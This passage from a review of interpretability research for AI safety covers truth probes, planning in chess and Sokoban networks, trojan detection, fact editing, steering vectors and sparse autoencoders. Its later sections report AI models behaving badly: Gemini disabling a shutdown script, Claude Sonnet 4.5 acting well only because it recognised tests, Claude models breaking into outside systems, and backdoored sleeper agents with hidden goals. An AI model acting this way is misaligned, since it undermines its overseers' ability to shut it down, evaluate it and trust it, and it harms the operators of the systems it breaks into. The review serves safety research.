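CCS gets its final answer by averaging $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. This gives 0.85 ("Yes") in the first row and 0.15 ("No") in the second, but the loss is the same in both. The method can therefore separate the two groups of statements without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, though they described how one could in principle choose without labels.

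They tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its average accuracy over five models was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after correcting for their bias towards particular answers, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. CCS probes trained on one dataset often worked on others, which suggests they weren't just picking up quirks of a single dataset.

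The most relevant test for alignment used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, and UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. The model seemed to represent the correct answer internally while giving a different one, but the prefix may have confused it, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The prompts didn't mislead most of the other models, and the researchers didn't test any actively deceptive model.

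### The feature that stands out

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the two loss terms can't identify truth. Let $h$ be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe can set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The probabilities then add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both loss terms are zero even though the probe answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters.

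The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can always express one. Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, therefore tested what CCS and similar methods find in practice. They took film reviews, which these methods normally classify as positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. With Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

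Real data rarely contains such an obvious distraction, so in another experiment the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. For these texts, almost half the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give, though the prompt didn't include it. Two other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the right answers. Ordinary changes to the wording also affected the results. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally.

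Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. When her opinion appears in the text, a probe can succeed by detecting whether it matches the answer at the end. Probes trained on the right answers worked well in all the experiments, so the activations did contain information about those answers. The unsupervised methods found a different feature because it was more prominent.

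A better set of logical tests might rule out the banana feature, but not necessarily the one for Alice's beliefs, because a person's beliefs are also mostly consistent. A language model needs to represent the beliefs of many people to predict what they write. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and find the one for the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many. Their objection closely matches ARC's diamond example, in which a model may represent both what is in the vault and what a person watching the cameras would believe.

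Labelled examples avoid the problem for questions that people can answer, but not where a model contains information that people lack. Researchers can also train probes to detect a particular kind of misbehaviour. In his later review, Charbel-Raphaël was very surprised by how well Anthropic's simple probes detected "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. He wanted to know whether the probes would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. Training a model to misbehave might create an unusually prominent feature, which would make the test easier than the real problem.

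### Looking ahead in chess

The strongest early evidence of planning came from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally combines a network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. The paper studied only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass and is still a very strong player without the search program. The network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens, so researchers can see which squares it stores information on.

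The researchers chose 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 before it plays the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made small changes to each position that greatly affected the network's choice but had little effect on the weaker version. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the probability of the right first move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. This effect was more than three times that of patching the most important unrelated square.

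One attention head often moved information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this single attention value to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Other heads followed the way particular pieces move, and the network seems to use them partly to work out the consequences of future moves. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line.

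The researchers got these results on positions they chose as likely to require looking ahead. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Searching is also harder than representing a good continuation, because it requires comparing that continuation with alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines of play and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

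Even when the network looks ahead, it doesn't always act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where the network finds the solution in its middle layers and then drops it. It concludes that look-ahead still operates there, but learned preferences for certain kinds of move override it. Assuming that the look-ahead mechanism determines every move would therefore lead to wrong predictions. Predictions based on a mechanism for deception could also be wrong, in either direction.

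### Plans in Sokoban and in rhyme

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2025, Thomas Bush and others studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planner. Using linear probes, they could read from its activations which way it was going to push boxes across particular squares, and editing these representations changed what it did. The network also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving, and this ability appeared in training at about the same time as the representations of its plans. Its method resembled a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which is much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had described than a gradient step on prediction error is.

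Language models can plan too, at least over short distances. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". It had therefore selected a likely ending in advance and written towards it, although training had scored it only one token at a time.

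In 2019 it was an open question whether training would produce anything like internal search. These experiments largely settle the question for board games and puzzles, and they support the prediction that tasks with many different situations favour networks that can look ahead. They provide much less evidence about objectives. The researchers found plans, but no separate place where the network stores the goal of its plans. A chess network may have the value of checkmate built into thousands of weights, with no separate part that someone could replace to make it play for a draw.

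### What would show that a network has a goal

A better test for a goal would use mazes that contain both cheese and another object, such as a coin. Researchers would look for a part of the network that determines which of the two the mouse pursues, and edit it. If the edit changed a goal, the mouse should go to the coin in unfamiliar mazes and find another route when someone blocks the first. Probes should still give the correct positions of both objects. Correct positions would rule out that the edit had only changed how the network represents the maze, which the experiments with channel 55 couldn't do.

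If researchers failed to find such a part, it might still exist, because they might have looked in the wrong place or used the wrong categories, as they did at first with Othello. They would have stronger evidence against a single goal if they could describe the network's behaviour as a set of separate tendencies and remove each one without changing the others. The description would also have to predict what the mouse does in new mazes better than any single goal does. The maze network looks more like a set of separate tendencies, but the three distances still left more than a sixth of its choices unexplained.

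None of these experiments tested deceptive alignment. The maze network had no information about its own training, and neither Othello nor chess gave a network an incentive to hide what it was doing. Researchers could also independently check every claim about the mouse's goals against its behaviour. If a model's behaviour conceals its goal, they have no such independent check unless they planted the goal themselves, as researchers have since done in audits of language models.

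## Whether the methods proved useful, and how verdicts changed

Researchers had already used planted faults in 2023 to test whether interpretability tools were useful. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, hid twelve trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a rule that makes a network give a specific wrong answer whenever the input contains a particular trigger. The team planted them by retraining a standard network on data that included a small share of altered or relabelled images.

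| Type of trigger | Example | How often the example works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley face pasted onto any picture makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 95.8% |
| Style | Any picture redrawn in the style of elephant skin becomes "ice cream" | 100% |
| Natural object | A photograph that contains a fork becomes "cicada" | 30.8% |

Nine tools then generated images designed to provoke each wrong answer. People who saw these images picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The team surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 who saw the images from all nine. No single tool helped people find the triggers more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers.

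One result is discouraging for auditing a network by inspecting selected parts. Casper and colleagues picked the internal neurons that most strongly promoted the wrong answer and generated images to excite them. These images helped people less than images generated to excite the wrong answer's own output. The team thought the network probably recognised a trigger through several neurons together, and that many of the neurons they had picked had little to do with the trigger. The best tools came from research on attacking networks.

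They also tested 16 saliency tools, which mark the parts of an image that affect the model's answer. These tools had the advantage of working on images that already contained the trigger, but most struggled to do better than a program that simply marks edges.

In some ways this test was easier than a real audit. Planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, and participants chose from a list of eight possible answers, which a real auditor wouldn't have. It was harder in that participants couldn't run their own experiments. None of the tools traced circuits, so the results are better evidence about tools that generate or highlight images than about mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

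### Finding a fact and changing it

Casper had wanted researchers to test their explanations by changing the network. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful change can be misleading too.

They studied ROME, a 2022 method for editing facts. ROME alters the weights of one MLP so that a model says, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Its developers had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the input with noise, to choose which layer to edit. In one case, the model completes a prompt about the Space Needle with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923, and adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back when researchers restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, so a return to 0.46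 would be an effect of about 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact, so one would expect them to be the best place to edit it.

Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. They edited each fact at different layers and scored each edit by how close it brought the probability of the new, false answer to 1. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (correlation −0.13). At most layers, the tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

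ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

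Nanda offered an explanation in his 2025 interview with Wiblin. If the early layers work roughly like a database, an editor could replace the record that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris, or leave it alone and add ten louder records that put it in Rome. Either way, the model will say the tower is in Rome and give train directions there. But the louder records have side effects. If someone mentions loving the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the model may answer "Rome".

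Nanda thinks the same problem affects "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If the method only suppresses the knowledge, anyone with the weights can probably recover it.

Hase and colleagues still thought that causal tracing reveals something about where a model carries information, but they argued that this is a different question from where an edit will work. That distinction weakens many earlier studies that claimed to find a mechanism and then confirmed it by editing the same place. Later work has looked at which parts of a model use a representation, as well as where it is. In a preliminary note from May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer a model's behaviour.

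### Steering without an explanation

Some researchers stopped looking for the mechanism and tried to change behaviour directly. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) extended the steering vectors from the maze network to language models. The method needs only two short prompts and no training.

1. Run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", and record the residual stream at one layer for each.
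2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference is the steering vector.
3. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the vector at the same layer, and let the model continue:

$$h^{*} = h + c\,(h_{\text{Love}} - h_{\text{Hate}})$$

Here $c$ sets the vector's strength. Without the vector, the model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

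Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. The vector also made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings, without making it worse at predicting unrelated ones. The gains on more practical tasks were smaller. A later version of the paper reports that steering reduced the average toxicity score of OPT, an older open model, from 0.134 to 0.112, though the text became noticeably less fluent. Llama 3 scored 0.114 without steering and 0.108 with it, so switching to a newer model helped almost as much as steering the old one.

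Kenneth Li, who had led the first Othello-GPT study, tried to make models more truthful. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

1. Give the model each question with a true or false answer, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and keep only the heads whose probes do best.
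3. For each of these heads, find a direction $\theta$ that points from false answers towards true ones, for example by subtracting the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones.
4. While the model writes an answer, shift each chosen head's output $z$ along its direction at every token:

$$z^{*} = z + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much the head's output normally varies along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention. The intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, the model in which Wu and colleagues had looked for an algorithm about prices.

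A model can get a perfect score for truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to everything. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how informative the answers were, and found that stronger steering made the model less helpful. Other language models did most of the grading, and a human check found that these models slightly overestimated truthfulness. The improvement was smaller on three other sets of questions. The method corrects common misconceptions well, but this is weak evidence that it found a general representation of truth.

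The researchers also reported that probes on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model were 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's answers. They took this as a sign that the model contains information it doesn't express in its answers. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the model has to write an answer, while a probe only has to choose between true and false and would be right half the time by guessing. The researchers did not claim a mechanistic understanding of what the intervention does inside the model.

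Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, turned this approach into a research programme and applied it to topics including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes its two steps. Researchers first show the model contrasting pairs of inputs to find how it represents a concept across many neurons, and then change that representation to control the output. Olah had warned about this concept-first approach, which can pick up something that merely accompanies the concept. But it passed a version of Casper's test that most circuits had not, because it gave people an easy way to change what a model does.

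### Whether understanding would speed up AI

Soares warned in 2023 that understanding AI would probably make it more capable before it made it safer. If researchers know which mechanism gives a model an ability, they can try to design a network that learns the ability sooner or uses less compute to perform it. Some people in the field argued against publishing partly for this reason.

Induction heads were the usual example of useful interpretability research. The developers of H3, a language model design from the end of 2022, wanted to know why existing alternatives to attention did worse on text, and they based one of their test tasks on induction heads. A successor called Hyena also relied on small recall tasks. Interpretability's contribution was real but fairly indirect, since the research suggested what a new design should be able to do, and the developers still had to find one that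 could.

In his 2023 essay, Charbel-Raphaël argued that once interpretability became useful, it would be too dangerous to publish. Reviewing the essay around the turn of 2025, he judged this generally wrong. Even if sparse autoencoders became useful, he didn't expect them to make models much more capable. He knew of a new architecture based on an interpretability finding, but doubted it would compete with using more computation. It also seemed to him easier to remove abilities with interpretability than to add them. Still, he wouldn't be very surprised if interpretability one day led to a way of training models on far less data.

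His retreat is a reasonable judgement about the work so far, but it is weaker evidence against Soares, who worried about a real science of how models think. The field had not produced one, so the absence of harm may partly reflect how little researchers understood.

### Three assessments

Charbel-Raphaël changed his view less on whether interpretability was useful. He still couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model. The same review mentions a possible exception from Sieve, a company that used sparse autoencoders to control a model whose prompts often exceeded 10,000 tokens. At that length, even the best models tended to ignore written instructions. Sieve said its method affected almost no unrelated prompts.

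He also acknowledged that he had undervalued understanding for its own sake, and that sparse autoencoders worked much better than he had expected. But he didn't see how to turn them into an argument that a model is safe. He expected that if researchers trained an autoencoder on a model with a hidden trigger, using only text that doesn't set it off, no deception feature would show up, because the model isn't deceiving anyone on that text.

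Amodei was far more optimistic in April 2025. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, and that developers could repeat after each attempt to fix them. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. But he also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those estimates the scan would probably come too late, so he called for more researchers and for export controls on chips to allow more time for the work.

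By the time Nanda spoke to Wiblin three months later, he had given up hope of full reverse engineering. He said he had once seen interpretability as having a low chance of being an "incredibly big deal", and now saw a high chance of a "medium big deal". He thought that identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would help a lot if developers also had other safeguards. When Wiblin pointed out that deception could be in the part nobody understands, Nanda said he didn't think any area of safety research could rule that out.

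Amodei and Nanda partly had different goals in mind. A scan can reliably find most problems without a full account of the model, so Nanda could be right about full reverse engineering and Amodei about diagnosis. They also emphasised different evidence. Amodei was encouraged by circuit tracing and the first audits, while Nanda had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders that did worse than he had hoped.

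### Google DeepMind gives up on reverse engineering

Nanda's team first tried to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. The numbers improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error would make possible. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says that he learned little in the first half of 2024 and much more once the team began to test the autoencoders on tasks with a clear measure of success.

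The team published negative results in early 2025 and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December that year, explains what the team had found.

| Task | How sparse autoencoders did |
|---|---|
| Discovering things nobody had thought to look for | Well. They revealed, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing |
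| Detecting a known concept in unfamiliar kinds of text | Mostly no better than ordinary linear probes |
| Removing knowledge from a model | Poorly |
| Stopping a model from noticing that it is in a test | No better than a steering vector made from one pair of prompts |

The second row tested the team's prediction that a classifier built from a few understandable features would hold up better on new data, and it mostly didn't. Another group's work on detecting personal information was an exception, but even there other methods outperformed the autoencoders when the text was only in English.

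The team therefore gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now picks a problem that matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and finds a related task it can measure on current models. It starts with the simplest method that might work. For example, to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the team first read the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine the model's internals.

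The team made this change more because of evidence than urgency. It argues that researchers need frequent feedback even if AGI is twenty years away, though it puts substantial weight on AGI arriving within two to five years and says it particularly values work that could be useful by then. It also gives technical reasons to doubt that full reverse engineering will work, including the autoencoders' persistent errors and the way networks compensate when someone removes a part.

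The results are strongest as evidence against sparse autoencoders, the tool the team tested most. They are weaker evidence against the goal of understanding a network completely, which the team says it can't rule out.

### From planted goals to real incidents

The most encouraging evidence came from investigations of particular models. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists among the year's main work in the area. In the kind of exercise Amodei had described, they trained a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

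Google DeepMind regards the study as great work but points out a weakness. A small fraction of the documents in the investigators' dataset were obviously suspicious ones used to plant the goal, so some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. If a model developed a goal by itself, there might be no such documents to find.

In the next case, nobody had planted anything in the model. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey made a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user. When the team subtracted this vector, the model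 misbehaved about 8% of the time. Changing the model's internals thus revealed misbehaviour that the usual tests no longer detected.

The interpretation of the 8% figure depends on what the vector contains. If it also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but considers it an important possibility to check. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it misbehave more, so someone who had tried only those vectors could have reached a different conclusion.

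By 2026, researchers had real incidents to explain, including four that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. In October, it published another report on unintended actions by Claude during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use.

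Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A model may type the same commands whether it represents the situation as a simulation or as an attack on a real company, but the two cases need different fixes. Interpretability is well suited to these investigations, but their conclusions are harder to check than an audit's because nobody holds a hidden correct answer to compare them with. Investigators can only test whether their explanation predicts what the model does when they change the circumstances or its activations.

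### Anthropic changes its priorities

Lindsey's update, published on 3 December 2026, is the clearest sign of how much the field has changed. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to catch misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

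One reason is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nanda said in 2025 that models thinking in English was extraordinarily convenient but fragile, and his team's investigation of Gemini depended on it. If researchers can no longer rely on written reasoning, they will have to look at activations in cases where reading used to be enough.

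Lindsey argues mainly from need, since models have misbehaved in serious ways and someone has to explain why. Google DeepMind's case, by contrast, relied heavily on experiments that had disappointed the team. Urgency is a good reason to choose work that produces useful results sooner, but it isn't evidence that slower work would fail, so Anthropic's change adds little to the technical case against full understanding.

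### Those who still want the whole explanation

Cammarata drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the trouble with sparse autoencoders. He argues that most neurons are already readable. If so, the autoencoders' errors show that the field chose the wrong tool. He proposes going back to the network's own neurons and circuits, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale, as Tigges and colleagues have begun to do.

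Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. If it is right, two of Google DeepMind's reasons for pessimism, superposition and reconstruction error, become much weaker. Others remain. Networks still compensate for missing parts, and models that work through many steps and use outside tools are still far more complicated than a single prediction.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* made the same argument as Ngo in 2023, that nobody can foresee the uses of basic science, and cited Newton and Darwin as examples. Google DeepMind's team accepts that open-ended research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. But it argues that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join will probably do more good on a practical problem. That depends on how many people are doing each kind of work, which the team admits it finds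 hard to judge. The team's argument is less convincing than it was in 2025 because Anthropic's team is now also moving towards practical problems.

Olah's original reason for wanting full understanding also still applies, since partial methods can't rule out hidden problems in a model. Google DeepMind would accept a complicated method from this research if it outperformed simple ones on a task that matters. A neuron-based account could meet that standard by finding a hidden goal that probes, steering and a search through the training data had missed.
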